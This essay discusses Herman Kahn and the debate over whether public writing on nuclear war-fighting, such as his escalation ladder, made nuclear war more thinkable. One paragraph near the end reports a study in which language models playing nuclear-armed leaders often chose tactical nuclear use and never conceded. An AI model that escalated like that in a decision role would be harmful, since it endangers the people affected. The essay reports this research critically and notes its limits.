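# Did public theorizing about nuclear war-fighting make nuclear war more thinkable?

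## How the argument over nuclear strategy writing began

From the late 1950s to the mid-1960s, a small group of American civilians published books and articles about how a nuclear war might start, how governments might fight it for limited ends, and how a country might recover afterwards. They were writing about nuclear war-fighting, which means planning to use nuclear weapons for military ends in a war, with limits and a way to end it, and not only to deter an attack by threatening retaliation. Military staffs had been doing such planning in secret for years, but now the public could read about it.

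The best known of these writers was Herman Kahn (1922–1983), a physicist by training, whose *On Thermonuclear War* came out in 1960. Some readers saw it as a defence of mass murder, others as a public service. The argument soon spread from Kahn's own views to whether describing a nuclear war in detail makes one more "thinkable" to everybody else, and if so, in what sense.

### The civilians at RAND

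Historians usually use the term "defense intellectuals" for the civilian analysts who developed American nuclear strategy from the 1950s on. Many of them worked at universities and at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California that the Air Force funded. RAND's staff included Kahn, the political scientist Bernard Brodie and the mathematically minded strategist Albert Wohlstetter.

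Even at the time, people found it odd that civilians led on such a subject. The atomic bomb had made experience of earlier wars seem useless. When Brodie heard about Hiroshima, he exclaimed that everything he had written was obsolete, James Pinkerton recounts in *Clown Prince of Nuclear War*, a review in The American Conservative of Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's biography of Kahn. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so a general had no more practice at it than a physicist did. When officers told Kahn that he was unqualified, he asked them how many thermonuclear wars they had fought recently. In place of experience, RAND offered game theory, role-playing war games and systems analysis, its method of comparing policies by modelling their costs and effects in numbers.

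The analysts' main subject was deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. Having the weapons is not enough. According to a 1964 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the enemy must understand that the other side can or might act against him, and must decide that the risks and possible losses of a step outweigh its gains.

In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on a policy called massive retaliation, the threat of an all-out nuclear strike on the Soviet Union in answer to an attack on the United States or any other serious provocation. The threat was believable as a response to Soviet bombs falling on Chicago, but much less believable as a response to Soviet troops moving into West Berlin, because carrying it out would bring Soviet missiles down on American cities. Kahn distinguished Type I deterrence, which prevents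 a direct attack on the United States, from Type II, which prevents extreme provocations short of that, such as an invasion of Western Europe. He thought massive retaliation was hopeless as Type II deterrence. Edmund Levin reports in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005) that Kahn told officers of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, that they had no war plans, only "wargasms".

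The terms "first strike" and "second strike" come up constantly in the argument. A first strike is the nuclear attack that opens a war, and strategists mostly had in mind one that would destroy the other side's weapons before they could be used. A second strike is the reply, made with whatever weapons survive. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter warned against confusing deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first, because one outmoded bomb from an obsolete aircraft might wreck a great many modern jets and missiles. A country that wants to deter an attack therefore has to consider which of its weapons would survive one.

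Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces rather than its cities. Civil defense covers the shelters, evacuation plans and food stocks meant to keep the population alive.

Counterforce targeting might spare millions of civilians, but a country that meant to strike first would also practise it. Shelters save lives, but they also make a threat to go to war more believable. Much of the hostility to Kahn came from people who saw only the dangers of these policies, though his admirers were just as capable of seeing only the benefits.

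### From lectures to a book

Kahn was born in New Jersey, studied physics in Los Angeles and joined RAND in the late 1940s. He began as an assistant to Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, who were working on the hydrogen bomb, and then turned to strategy. He made his name with his briefings for officers and analysts, which could last three days and which he filled with jokes, charts and invented crises. Levin reports Ghamari-Tabrizi's view that Kahn's ideas were in the RAND mainstream and that his style set him apart.

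Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of twelve hours of lectures he gave at Princeton University in 1959. RAND sponsored the 651-page book, and Princeton University Press published it. Kahn argued, very roughly, that a nuclear war could happen, that a prepared country could survive one, and that preparing would make one less likely. Shortly before the book appeared, a magazine for Air Force readers ran an extract with an approving note from the editors. In the extract, Kahn told readers who were uneasy about a capability for "initiating, fighting, and terminating all kinds of wars" that he sympathised with their attitude but thought it close to irresponsible.

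Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* sold 30,000 copies, according to *Herman Kahn* (2010), John Wohlstetter's compendium for the Hudson Institute, the think tank that Kahn co-founded in 1961 after leaving RAND. That is a lot for a long, repetitive book full of tables, but it reached very few people in a country of about 180 million. Most Americans who had an opinion about Kahn must have formed it from reviews, from his shorter book *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), or from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). The film borrowed lines from the book, along with its "doomsday machine", an imaginary device that would automatically destroy the world in response to an attack. If the writing did change public attitudes, it did so largely through people who attacked or mocked it.

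The quarrel over what strategists may decently study began before Kahn became its target. In August 1958 a newspaper reported that a research agency working for the Defense Department was studying the conditions under which the United States would do better to surrender than to continue a lost war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Surrender* describes a "tremendous furor" among high officials in Washington. They were angry because they assumed that studying something is close to recommending it. Critics with quite different politics soon made the same assumption about Kahn.

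### The first reviews

The review that everybody remembers came from James R. Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, in that magazine in 1961. Newman wondered whether Herman Kahn existed at all, since no one could write or think like this. He condemned it as "a moral tract on mass murder" that taught readers to plan the crime, commit it, escape punishment for it and justify it. (Kahn, who weighed some 300 pounds, said that he answered the doubts about his existence by gaining another ten.)

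Planning, committing and justifying are separate charges, and justifying is the most serious. A manual can explain how to do something without calling it right, but Newman claimed that this one did both.

A student reviewer in The Harvard Crimson in February 1961 was much friendlier. He liked Kahn's precision. Where other writers spoke vaguely of alerting the strategic forces, Kahn listed what that might involve, from putting more bombers on alert to beginning the countdown on missiles. The reviewer retold one of Kahn's invented crises, in which the Soviet Union announces that it will take over Western Europe at the rate of one nation a month and gives the President time to reflect that any reply would be either useless or suicidal. He also counted at least fifteen concrete arms control proposals, which he expected to surprise readers. He predicted that anyone who finished the book would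 be angry, in a direction that depended almost entirely on what they had thought beforehand. If he was right, the book hardened opinions more than it changed them, which would weaken the case that it had large effects of either kind.

The most useful early review is probably *Agonising Misappraisal*, a mixed one that the physicist Peierls (1961) wrote for the London *Spectator*. He began by agreeing with Kahn that people refuse to think about unpleasant facts, and that their reluctance grows with the horror. He also thought Kahn was right to warn against sloppy reasoning. Before the Second World War, experts had predicted that heavy bombing would make life in cities impossible, but people in English and German cities had lived through it.

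Peierls did not believe Kahn's survival estimates. He accepted the arithmetic but objected to the assumptions: that an attacker would choose his targets rationally and concentrate on military bases, that government would still function well enough to ration food and fuel, and that production would fall only in proportion to the destruction. He was staggered to find Kahn admitting, on page 92, that the study had so far treated blast, radioactivity and casualties as if each occurred by itself. He remarked that a layman would try to picture them all happening together. Kahn concluded that, given enough preparation, a loss of five or perhaps even twenty million Americans might in some circumstances be tolerable. Peierls found this "most unconvincing", and he finished the book more persuaded than ever of the need for disarmament.

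Opinion did not divide neatly between hawks and doves. Hubert Humphrey, a liberal senator, put an abridged version into the *Congressional Record* and praised its honesty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) reported both Newman's charge of "bloodthirsty irrationality" and the view of Ralph Lapp, another writer on nuclear matters, who had classed Kahn among the disarmers. It also noted that psychologists, clergy, doctors and city planners were now arguing about subjects that soldiers and politicians had once kept to themselves.

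### Four meanings of "thinkable"

This disagreement was partly about Kahn's book and partly about the word "thinkable". Reviewers were already playing on the word in *Which Unthinkable Thoughts Do We Think?* (1961). People who said that Kahn had made nuclear war thinkable could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

A nuclear war is thinkable in the sense of *possible* if people believe it can happen. Kahn insisted on this sense. Kirkus Reviews' *Thinking About the Unthinkable* quotes him as granting that such a war might seem unthinkable, immoral, insane, hideous or highly unlikely, and adding that "it is not impossible".

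Nuclear war is *plannable* if officials have worked out options for it. By this test it was thinkable before the public had heard of Kahn. The United States had around 18,000 nuclear weapons in 1960 and detailed plans for using them, according to The Economist's *What would nuclear war look like in the 21st century?*. An official could know the plans and still find them monstrous. John Rubel, a defence official who attended one planning meeting, wrote that it reminded him of the Wannsee conference, where Nazi officials prepared the extermination of the European Jews.

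Nuclear war is *acceptable* if people judge it permissible. A contributor to Partisan Review (1962) complained that millions of Americans had so little compassion and good sense that they accepted their country's nuclear policy. He blamed general frustration for making so many of them willing to consider nuclear war.

Albert Wohlstetter addressed the likelihood of nuclear war in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, as printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He disputed the common assumption that a general thermonuclear war was extremely unlikely and called the balance between the two sides precarious. He was describing a danger that he thought already existed, whereas a critic who says that strategists made war more likely is making a claim about the effects of their writing.

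### What the critics had to show

The normalization thesis is the claim that detailed, detached writing about a catastrophe makes people more willing to accept or choose it. Its clearest early statement is in The New York Review of Books, in a July 1965 review of Kahn's *On Escalation*, which set out a ladder of 44 steps from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. The reviewer wrote that Kahn was turning the traumatic into the ordinary, and that people recoiled because they feared that "the more ordinary it seems, the more likely it will be to occur".

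That sentence combines several claims. Kahn would have readily agreed that he wanted readers to see nuclear war as possible and officials to plan for it. Evidence that he succeeded would not show that anyone came to find nuclear war acceptable or that it became more likely. Thinking about a danger can also lead people to take precautions, as when they buckle their seat belts because they have thought about crashes. Supporters of the thesis have to explain how thinking about nuclear war and planning for it would make it more acceptable or more likely.

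One possible explanation is familiarity. The 1965 reviewer thought that people stop being shocked by something they discuss often enough. He asked who would be shocked if the President used small atomic bombs in Vietnam tomorrow, and suggested that the public might already have crossed that threshold in its mind. Yet at the end of the same review he wrote that public opinion was stopping the United States from climbing the escalation ladder, and cited Kahn himself as his authority. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and he offered no survey for either.

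The other candidate is calculation, and Peierls explained its logic without accusing anybody. If all governments believe that any nuclear war would annihilate both sides, no sane one will start one, however serious the provocation. Once they believe that the damage would be less than total, striking first can seem the lesser evil in a bad enough crisis. An estimate of survivors therefore bears directly on what a government might be willing to do. A critic in Partisan Review (1963) relied on the same connection when he wrote that no cause could justify a nuclear war, because "nothing we value will survive it". His moral conclusion depends on a prediction that Kahn denied.

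The two sides were often arguing about different claims, with Kahn defending "possible" while Newman attacked "acceptable", but they also had a real disagreement. Kahn did say that certain losses might be tolerable, and his version of deterrence required Soviet leaders to believe that an American president might choose war under enough pressure. It is difficult to convince Soviet leaders of this without also making it at least a little more believable to officials in Washington.

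The argument produced several positions. The first is that the writing helps to prevent war, because governments that have thought through the dangers can avoid blundering into them and can make threats that an enemy believes. The second, the normalization thesis, is that the writing made nuclear war more thinkable. The third is that the writing had little influence. Pinkerton holds that Kahn "never came close to the real levers of power", although he thinks that later intellectuals in Kahn's tradition did reach them. But Alan Shuttleworth, in *Closed System*, a hostile review of Kahn's 1962 book, called the idea of a controlled nuclear war "the accepted orthodoxy among western strategists", which suggests that the writing had influence unless the strategists already believed the idea.

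The fourth position is that the writing provoked a public reaction against nuclear war. Kahn's frank talk about the dead persuaded some of his listeners that governments ought to ban nuclear weapons, which he had not intended. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner, thought the chapters on life after a war proved why nobody should ever fight one. Norman Thomas, the veteran American socialist, recommended Kahn to people who, like him, saw universal disarmament as the only hope.

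## What Kahn argued, and how the escalation ladder works

By the late 1950s, many Americans assumed that a nuclear war would kill everybody. Nevil Shute's best-selling novel *On the Beach* and its film adaptation had dramatized the idea. A short Hoover Institution piece on *On Thermonuclear War* presents Kahn's book as a reply to that idea. Kahn insisted that disasters "come in very different sizes".

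Kahn (1959) had made the argument a year earlier in *How Many Can Be Saved*, which reported on a study he and some colleagues had done at RAND. A thermonuclear war would be a catastrophe, he wrote, and in some ways an unprecedented one, but it "would still be a limited catastrophe". How limited might depend sharply on how the country had prepared. For the next ten or fifteen years, and perhaps for much longer, he argued, practical measures could come "pretty close to preserving a reasonable semblance of our prewar society".

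The first part of this is hard to disagree with. A war in which each side fires three missiles differs from one in which each side fires everything. Preparation must also matter to some extent, since a person in a deep shelter is safer from fallout than a person in the street. Nearly all the dispute is about "pretty close" and how much safety a government could buy.

### "Tragic but distinguishable"

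The most notorious page of *On Thermonuclear War* has a small table, in the opening chapter, titled "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". Louis Menand describes it in his New Yorker essay on Kahn, excerpted in *Very interesting. Check out the whole story* (2005). The table pairs the number of dead with the time the economy would need to recover, ranging from two million dead and one year to 160 million dead and a hundred years. The United States had about 180 million people, so the last row leaves about one American in nine alive. Underneath, Kahn asked, "Will the survivors envy the dead?" He answered no, and Menand thinks every argument in the book rests on that answer.

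The important word in the title is "distinguishable". Someone who sees no difference between two million deaths and a hundred million has no reason to prefer a policy that leads to two million. Kahn believed that the public had thought roughly this way in the early 1950s but could tell the difference by the end of the decade, and he wanted them to keep making the distinction.

The recovery times in Kahn's table need more justification than the death estimates. His main historical example, which John Wohlstetter summarises, was the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The Germans destroyed most of its armed forces, occupied territory with 40 percent of its people and industry, and cost it a third of its wealth. It rebuilt in six years. This shows that a modern state can survive far more damage than people expect. But the Soviet Union suffered its losses over several years, with a working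 government and a large unoccupied hinterland, whereas Kahn thought a thermonuclear war might last a few hours. Peierls's complaint that Kahn had treated blast, radioactivity and casualties one at a time also applies here.

Kahn knew that his numbers looked more certain than they were. He defended them on the ground that only quantities let people communicate even an intuition accurately, and he pointed out that he had been careful to write "could", "may" and "might" a good deal. That's a fair defence of the prose, but there is nowhere to put "might" in a column of figures. (The political scientist Philip Green later attacked this whole style of calculation as false science.)

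### Three kinds of deterrence

Kahn connected casualty estimates to foreign policy by reasoning that, if wars can turn out differently, a country's threat to go to war is more believable when that country expects to suffer less.

Kahn distinguished three types of deterrence. Type I deters a direct attack on the United States, and Type II deters extreme provocations elsewhere. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) defined the third, which he also called tit-for-tat deterrence, as deterring acts by making a potential aggressor afraid that limited responses, military or otherwise, would leave him with no profit. A country might answer a border raid with a raid of its own, or a trade restriction with another.

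The three types require different preparations. For Type I, a country needs weapons that would survive a surprise attack. For Type III, it needs ordinary troops and some economic leverage. Type II is awkward because it has the same problem as massive retaliation.

In the extract that Air Force readers saw in 1960, Kahn imagined a United States that had an excellent Type I deterrent but had neglected everything else, while the Soviet Union gradually tightened its grip on Berlin. American negotiators would hint that their country might do something very violent, but they would be afraid to say what, because no specific threat would be credible. Kahn wrote that if the United States would not accept a Soviet retaliatory blow under any provocation, it had in effect signed a nonaggression treaty, with almost 200 million American hostages to guarantee it.

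Kahn concluded that the country needed to be able to fight and survive a war for as long as that was technically possible. He valued shelters and evacuation plans as insurance against an unintended war, but he also openly recommended them to support Type II threats, which understandably frightened people.

But Kahn thought a threat could be good without being a threat to kill people. In the Berlin case, the strongest American threat he could find was rearmament. If the Soviet Union humiliated the United States there, Americans would probably roughly double defence spending, to around $100 billion a year, and the NATO allies would draw closer together. The Soviets would gain a city but face a much stronger enemy. Kahn thought something similar had already happened to them over Korea.

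### The doomsday machine

Kahn invented the idea of a doomsday machine to challenge those who believed that the best way to keep the peace was to make war automatically fatal. Many people who had seen *Dr. Strangelove* must have mistakenly thought he wanted somebody to build one.

According to John Wohlstetter's compendium, Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first four. Nothing could be more frightening or inexorable, an enemy who understood it would certainly find it persuasive, and it might be cheap. Kahn also described related machines, including a "Homicide Pact Machine" for answering a direct nuclear attack and a "Doomsday in a Hurry Machine" whose owner announces in advance which lesser provocations will set it off.

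Hardly anybody wants such a device to exist, because of the last two items on the list. A faulty sensor, or an enemy general who doubts the announcement, could kill everyone with no chance to reconsider. Kahn reported asking people to choose between two systems. No enemy could knock out the first, but it had a one percent risk of accidental war. The second was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most people chose the second, so they already cared about control, even when it meant somewhat weaker deterrence.

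Kahn thought massive retaliation had the machine's faults but lacked its one great merit, which was that it would retaliate automatically. A president who had threatened to destroy the Soviet Union over Berlin would still have to give the order, knowing that the Soviets would strike back. "The nation does not destroy itself in cold blood", Kahn wrote. Once the president's anger had cooled, he would see more sense in making the best of a bad situation than in taking revenge. The allies could see this too. The American threat was too dangerous to live with if they believed it, and gave them no protection if they didn't.

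So a government needed responses between doing nothing and destroying everything. In 1960 Kahn said little about what these responses were or in what order they might come.

### From rung 1 to rung 44

According to Prospect, even Kahn wrote in *On Thermonuclear War* as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 then suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation one step at a time, at least in its early stages. Kahn published *On Escalation* three years later.

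Kahn described a typical escalating crisis as a competition in taking risks. Either side could win by making a bigger effort, as long as the other did not match it. Fear that the other will react or overreact usually restrains each side more than the losses from the step itself. The ladder arranges the possible steps by how intense the conflict has become. The Harvard Crimson (1965) called it an abstract model and counted forty-four rungs and six thresholds. A threshold is a boundary, recognised by both sides, that marks a change in the kind of conflict. The thresholds separate the rungs into seven groups, and Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* includes long extracts describing what each group contains.

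| Group | Rungs | Typical steps | Threshold below this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis maneuvering | 1–3 | Unfriendly gestures, solemn declarations | (none) |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Shows of force, mobilization, harassment, armed confrontation | Don't rock the boat |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Breaking off relations, conventional war, nuclear ultimatums | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Limited local use of nuclear weapons, evacuation of most city people | No use of nuclear weapons |
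| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Single strikes on the enemy's homeland, reprisals in turn | The homeland as sanctuary |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Large attacks on the enemy's weapons | Central war |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Attacks on cities, ending in "spasm" war | No attacks on cities |

Oddly, a nuclear weapon can go off on rung 15, "barely nuclear war", which is well below the threshold for nuclear use. Kahn put it there because he thought both governments might agree to treat the explosion as an accident. Prospect remarks drily that he wrote of "serious nuclear warfare" as though there were another sort, but Kahn did mean to distinguish it from a less serious kind.

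The upper rungs matter even if nobody gets near them. Kahn wrote that they "cast a long shadow before them", however remote they seem. Two governments arguing over a road permit both know how far the dispute could escalate, and the one that fears escalation more will tend to give way sooner.

### A crisis over Berlin

The example below shows how the ladder works by moving up some of its rungs. The events are imaginary, but the rungs and their meanings are Kahn's.

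The Soviet Union announces that Western rights of access to Berlin will lapse in six months. This is rung 1, an ostensible crisis. Both governments use the language of crisis without quite meaning it, and Washington should infer that Moscow wants to bargain. Congress replies with a resolution to defend the city (rung 3), from which Moscow can infer that backing down would now hurt the President politically at home. He makes backing down more damaging still by giving a speech that ties Berlin to the survival of NATO. Kahn called this kind of move "bridge-burning" and put it on rung 4. Linking several issues makes it harder for Moscow to believe that the President can retreat on one of them.

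The crisis has involved only words until the United States flies troops to West Germany (rung 5) and calls up reserves (rung 6). Moscow should conclude that the Americans are willing to use force and to speed up the arms race. Soviet officials then start finding faults in the papers of every truck on the road to Berlin (rung 7), and unidentified men shoot at a patrol (rung 8). Since Moscow can deny the shooting, Washington may infer that the Soviets are testing American nerve and have not yet decided on a war. On rung 9, tanks face each other across a checkpoint.

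The crisis changes character when the United States breaks off diplomatic relations in a deliberately provocative way (rung 10) and puts its bombers and missiles on full alert (rung 11). Suppose fighting then starts on the road, with thousands of soldiers involved (rung 12). Both armies have nuclear weapons but don't use them, and each side is meant to conclude from this that the other still wants to keep the war limited. If the United States doesn't want to reinforce a losing fight, it can instead blockade a Soviet ally on the other side of the world (rung 13), which raises the general level of the conflict while keeping each separate act fairly modest.

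Next Moscow issues a nuclear ultimatum (rung 16) and moves a fifth of its city population into the countryside (rung 17). It may be acting out of prudence, to bargain, or both. But the United States could no longer easily kill the evacuated people in reply to an attack, so Washington might take the evacuation for the start of one. Kahn said that nobody could reliably predict the consequences of this step. If the crisis went on to rung 21, one side would use a nuclear weapon locally. Kahn expected the purpose to be warning or punishment more than military advantage. The strike would signal, roughly, that worse could follow but had not yet.

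The messages depend on both governments ranking the steps in about the same order, and Kahn's own criteria show how their rankings could differ. Michael Krepon (2009), a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security research institute, quotes eight of these criteria in a blog post titled *Herman Kahn*, including the damage done, the provocation offered, the precedents broken, and the apparent closeness to all-out war. An evacuation kills nobody but looks very close to all-out war, while a border battle kills thousands but breaks hardly any precedents. Two sensible governments could disagree about which of these is the higher rung, and each would then think that the other had skipped rungs.

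### Escalation dominance

In the Berlin story, the Soviet Union has more troops nearby and would probably win on the conventional rungs. The United States can improve its position only by threatening to climb to a rung where it would do better. If the Soviet leaders believe the United States would do better there, and on every rung they could climb to afterwards, their only good move is to settle. The United States then has what Kahn called escalation dominance.

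In a posthumous book, which John Wohlstetter also excerpts, Kahn stated the standard strictly: Soviet leaders must "always consider conciliation to be preferable to continued conflict and escalation". He accepted that this required much greater forces than "assured destruction", the ability to devastate an attacker in a second strike, but thought it necessary because the United States had promised to defend Western Europe as well as itself.

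Nerve also matters. Kahn used the phrase "rationality of irrationality" for the advantage a government may gain when its enemy expects it to behave wildly. A leader who seems mad enough can win a contest that his forces would lose. Kahn did not recommend the method to Americans. He thought looking "insane and dauntless" might suit a totalitarian state but was unavailable to a democracy with democratic allies.

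The two sides can't both have escalation dominance on the same rungs, though both can want it or wrongly believe they have it. The forces that give a country an advantage on the upper rungs are also much the same as those it would need for a first strike. Kahn had warned in 1960 about the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side considers striking because it thinks the other is considering it. A serious attempt at escalation dominance would give both sides more reason for that fear.

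### The threshold called "nuclear war is unthinkable"

Between rungs 9 and 10, Kahn placed a threshold called "nuclear war is unthinkable". "Unthinkable" here describes a state of disbelief, which he called nuclear incredulity, rather than the moral judgment the word often expresses, that no decent person would do such a thing. People know in the abstract that the weapons exist and that somebody could fire them, but they do not really believe that it might happen. Kahn included himself, describing this as an incredulity "that all of us share".

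Extracts in the Baloogan Campaign Wiki show how Kahn expected this incredulity to end. A provocative break in diplomatic relations would put a crisis just past the threshold. Most decision-makers and part of the population would begin, perhaps gradually, to see stockpiles that had seemed "unreal and hypothetical" as a real threat. By the time of a nuclear ultimatum on rung 16, the incredulity would have vanished.

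On Kahn's account, a crisis makes nuclear war thinkable, in the sense of *possible*, and books seem to do much less. The publisher's summary of his *On Escalation* says that incredulity paralyses the imagination "even for the professional analyst", though such people read and wrote about nuclear war for a living. This is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that disbelief will keep the peace, because the disbelief would disappear in a crisis, just when it was needed.

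A critic could fairly reply that the restraint that matters is the judgement that using nuclear weapons is wrong, and that disbelief in nuclear war never protected anybody. A crisis need not remove that judgement. Someone can become convinced that a nuclear war may happen and be more horrified by it than before, as Bertrand Russell was.

Kahn also took this restraint seriously, but discussed it at the next threshold up. He wrote that no other line in warfare was "so sanctified by convention, so ratified by emotion" as the one between using nuclear weapons and not using them. He thought that two or three uses would wear away the belief that such use is "exceptional or immoral", and that people can seldom restore a custom once they have broken it. He therefore thought it would be extremely short-sighted for the United States to cross the line for mere convenience. So Kahn accepted a version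 of the normalization thesis, in which using nuclear weapons makes further use acceptable.

It is less clear whether Kahn thought words could do the same, and some of his remarks support his opponents' case. He noted that hardly any Americans in 1965 objected to keeping the bomber force constantly ready to attack, though people would have objected strongly ten years earlier. The alert had gradually become routine without anyone using a weapon. He also observed that a country can start a nuclear war without first mobilizing its citizens, so the restraints on one are "chiefly intellectual, ethical, or doctrinal". If he was right, a book that changes strategic doctrine directly affects those restraints, though it might strengthen or weaken them.

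Kahn thought that public discussion had changed people's minds. He used to ask his audiences what the President would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York. By his account, the overwhelming majority around 1960 would have chosen some kind of large counterattack without further communication with Moscow. By 1965 the overwhelming majority suggested using the hot line, the direct link between the two governments. He credited "both serious and fictionalized discussions". But his audiences were not a representative sample of the public, he was describing the earlier answers from memory, and the missile crisis, which happened in between, may also explain the change. Still, if the change was real, people had become more ready to believe that a nuclear exchange could stop partway, and much less ready to kill a hundred million people in reply to one bomb. The normalization thesis, at least in its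 simple form, predicts the first of these changes but does not easily explain the second.

### A metaphor and a checklist

Kahn's claims for the ladder were modest. He called it a metaphor and suggested that a department store with seven floors would be an equally good one, with decision-makers taking the elevator and choosing from what each floor offers. He also called it a "scenario generator" and, in a passage John Wohlstetter quotes, a methodological device that gives "a convenient list of the many options" in a two-sided confrontation.

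Kahn never claimed that a crisis would go through the rungs in order, or that his order was permanent. He put an exemplary attack on a population at rung 29, but said it would probably have belonged much higher in any crisis of the mid-1960s. A break in diplomatic relations could be a grave warning or a frivolous gesture, depending on the circumstances. With so many qualifications, the ladder would be nearly worthless as a forecast, but it is quite good as a checklist because a planner can use it to remember other options.

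Critics, however, thought that because the rungs were numbered, an official at rung 20 would naturally look at rung 21 and see it as one more step rather than as the first deliberate nuclear attack since Nagasaki. The 1965 reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that Kahn had gone beyond thinking about the unthinkable and was now speculating on how "we can do the unthinkable", and perhaps get away with it.

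Kahn replied that the ladder shows many ways a small dispute can grow into total war, but that nothing obliges a government to take any of them. He added that ignorance was no safer, because a government that had never considered the alternatives might attack cities "simply out of a failure to have thought about what it was doing". He had been shocked to find people who approved of picturing every nuclear war as a spasm, for the humane reason that this would keep war unthinkable. He found the idea among extreme militarists as well as in the peace movement.

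This answers the charge of inevitability well enough, but it does less to answer the charge that the ladder suggests control, which seems to me more serious. Krepon objects that the literature on escalation relied on rational choice, which might be scarce once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. He also says that it assumed Soviet commanders would respect the rungs, and that this turned out after the Cold War to have been badly mistaken. A threshold works only if both sides recognise it, and Kahn had partly conceded that they might not. He wrote that neither side's governments and planners necessarily understood the reasons for sparing cities, and that the American policy of doing so was not very firmly held even at home. *War's Logic* (2021), a history of American strategic thought, concludes that Kahn argued "largely in vain" that escalation was a bargaining process with steps along the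 way.

The ladder metaphor is also much more useful for understanding escalation than de-escalation. Kahn observed that one aggressive government can start a quarrel, but that reaching an agreement usually requires both sides.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recently used Kahn's ladder as a menu of moves for three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), which played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. He cut the 44 rungs to 30 options, running from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and gave the models the descriptions without the numbers. On each turn both players moved at once, after announcing an intention they didn't have to follow, and random accidents sometimes pushed a move higher than the player had chosen. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three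 times, twice because of an accident. No model picked any of the eight options for making a concession. These results don't show that having a ladder encourages escalation, because Payne ran no games without one and had no human players facing the same choices. The states also had victory conditions to meet, and the prompts mentioned "escalation control". Payne suggests, as one of several possible explanations, that the models had learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

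## The case for analysing nuclear war in public

Many critics of *On Thermonuclear War* thought that nobody should have written such a book, but they did not claim that Kahn had got anything wrong. *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962), from the opening pages of *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, answers them directly. It is probably the best short statement of the strategists' case, partly because Kahn concedes more than he had to.

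Kahn lists three objections to analysing nuclear war in public. Some people think that no one should consider nuclear war in a detailed and rational way. Others would allow it as long as the military, or at least the government, does it in secret. A third group accepts that outsiders will do some of it but doesn't want the public to see the results. Kahn needed more than one argument because someone who wants governments to think hard about nuclear war may still want them to keep quiet about it.

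### Victorian silence

Kahn begins with forced prostitution in Victorian England. By his account, traffickers forced thousands of girls a year into brothels, and continued for years after other European countries had largely stopped the practice. He blames silence. Respectable people could not discuss the subject, so nobody could rouse the public to act, and society kept girls so innocent that they did not recognise the danger. He also cites patients who go without treatment because they don't know the symptoms, are ashamed of them, or can't bear to think about them.

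The comparison shows an important difference between a taboo on mentioning a harm and a taboo on the harm itself. The first may even protect the harm, because people who find a subject too disgusting to discuss can feel that they have taken a stand against it while those responsible carry on as before. Refusing to read Kahn's book, for example, did not reduce the number of nuclear weapons.

But people were openly discussing nuclear war after *On the Beach*. Kahn's critics objected specifically to discussing how to fight and survive one. The closest Victorian equivalent would be a handbook on running brothels with fewer injuries. Some reformers might have defended the handbook because brothels would exist anyway, while others would have said that it made the trade respectable. The dispute over Kahn was much the same. Exposure also hurt traffickers, who depended on secrecy, whereas a government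 that relies on deterrence wants its enemy to know about its weapons.

Kahn granted that people can perhaps avoid or reduce some evils by not thinking or talking about them. He wrote that everyone is going to die, and that it is surely a good thing that few people spend much time dwelling on it. But he objected to silence when "our reluctance to consider danger brings danger nearer".

This is a large concession, because it turns a dispute about principle into one about facts. Some dangers do grow when people discuss them. When depositors hear talk of a bank failing, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. The "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" that Kahn had warned about works in much the same way, since a government that often hears about first strikes has more reason to suspect that its enemy is considering one. An accidental launch is more like a disease, in that discussing it doesn't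 make it more likely, and engineers can't design good safeguards without discussing it. So Kahn's test might well favour public discussion of accidents and count against public discussion of first strikes, though he doesn't draw this distinction in the essay.

### Whether to think about it at all

Critics who opposed all detailed thought about nuclear war feared that it would make planners callous. Kahn replied that such thinking was bound to look hard-hearted, but that the planners had not chosen the problem. Most Americans would not accept either substantial unilateral disarmament or a preventive war, so they were going to live with terrifying weapons, and somebody had to weigh the risks. That meant asking how likely an accidental war was, how many lives a president would risk by standing firm in a crisis, and whether it was all right to risk half a billion or a billion people, but not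 three billion. Anyone who supports keeping the weapons has already given some answer to these questions, perhaps without noticing.

That is a good argument for thinking about nuclear war, but it doesn't show that doing so is harmless, because necessary work can still make the people who do it callous.

Kahn also thought that refusing to analyse the danger was harmful. He wrote that people who assume the worst is inevitable become defeatist, neglect preparations that seem useless, and feel pressure towards either preventive war or giving too much away. Peierls had argued nearly the reverse, that governments which expect annihilation will not start a war. The two claims are compatible because they concern different beliefs. A government has a strong reason to avoid war if it thinks any war would be total, but it may be tempted to act first or to surrender if it thinks a total war will come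 sooner or later.

Other critics suspected the motives of anyone who studied war for a living. Kahn answered that a repressed sadist can still be a useful surgeon. That defence is fair enough when the strategist is doing arithmetic, which anyone can check, but less convincing when he says that a certain number of deaths might be tolerable, because readers are then relying on his values.

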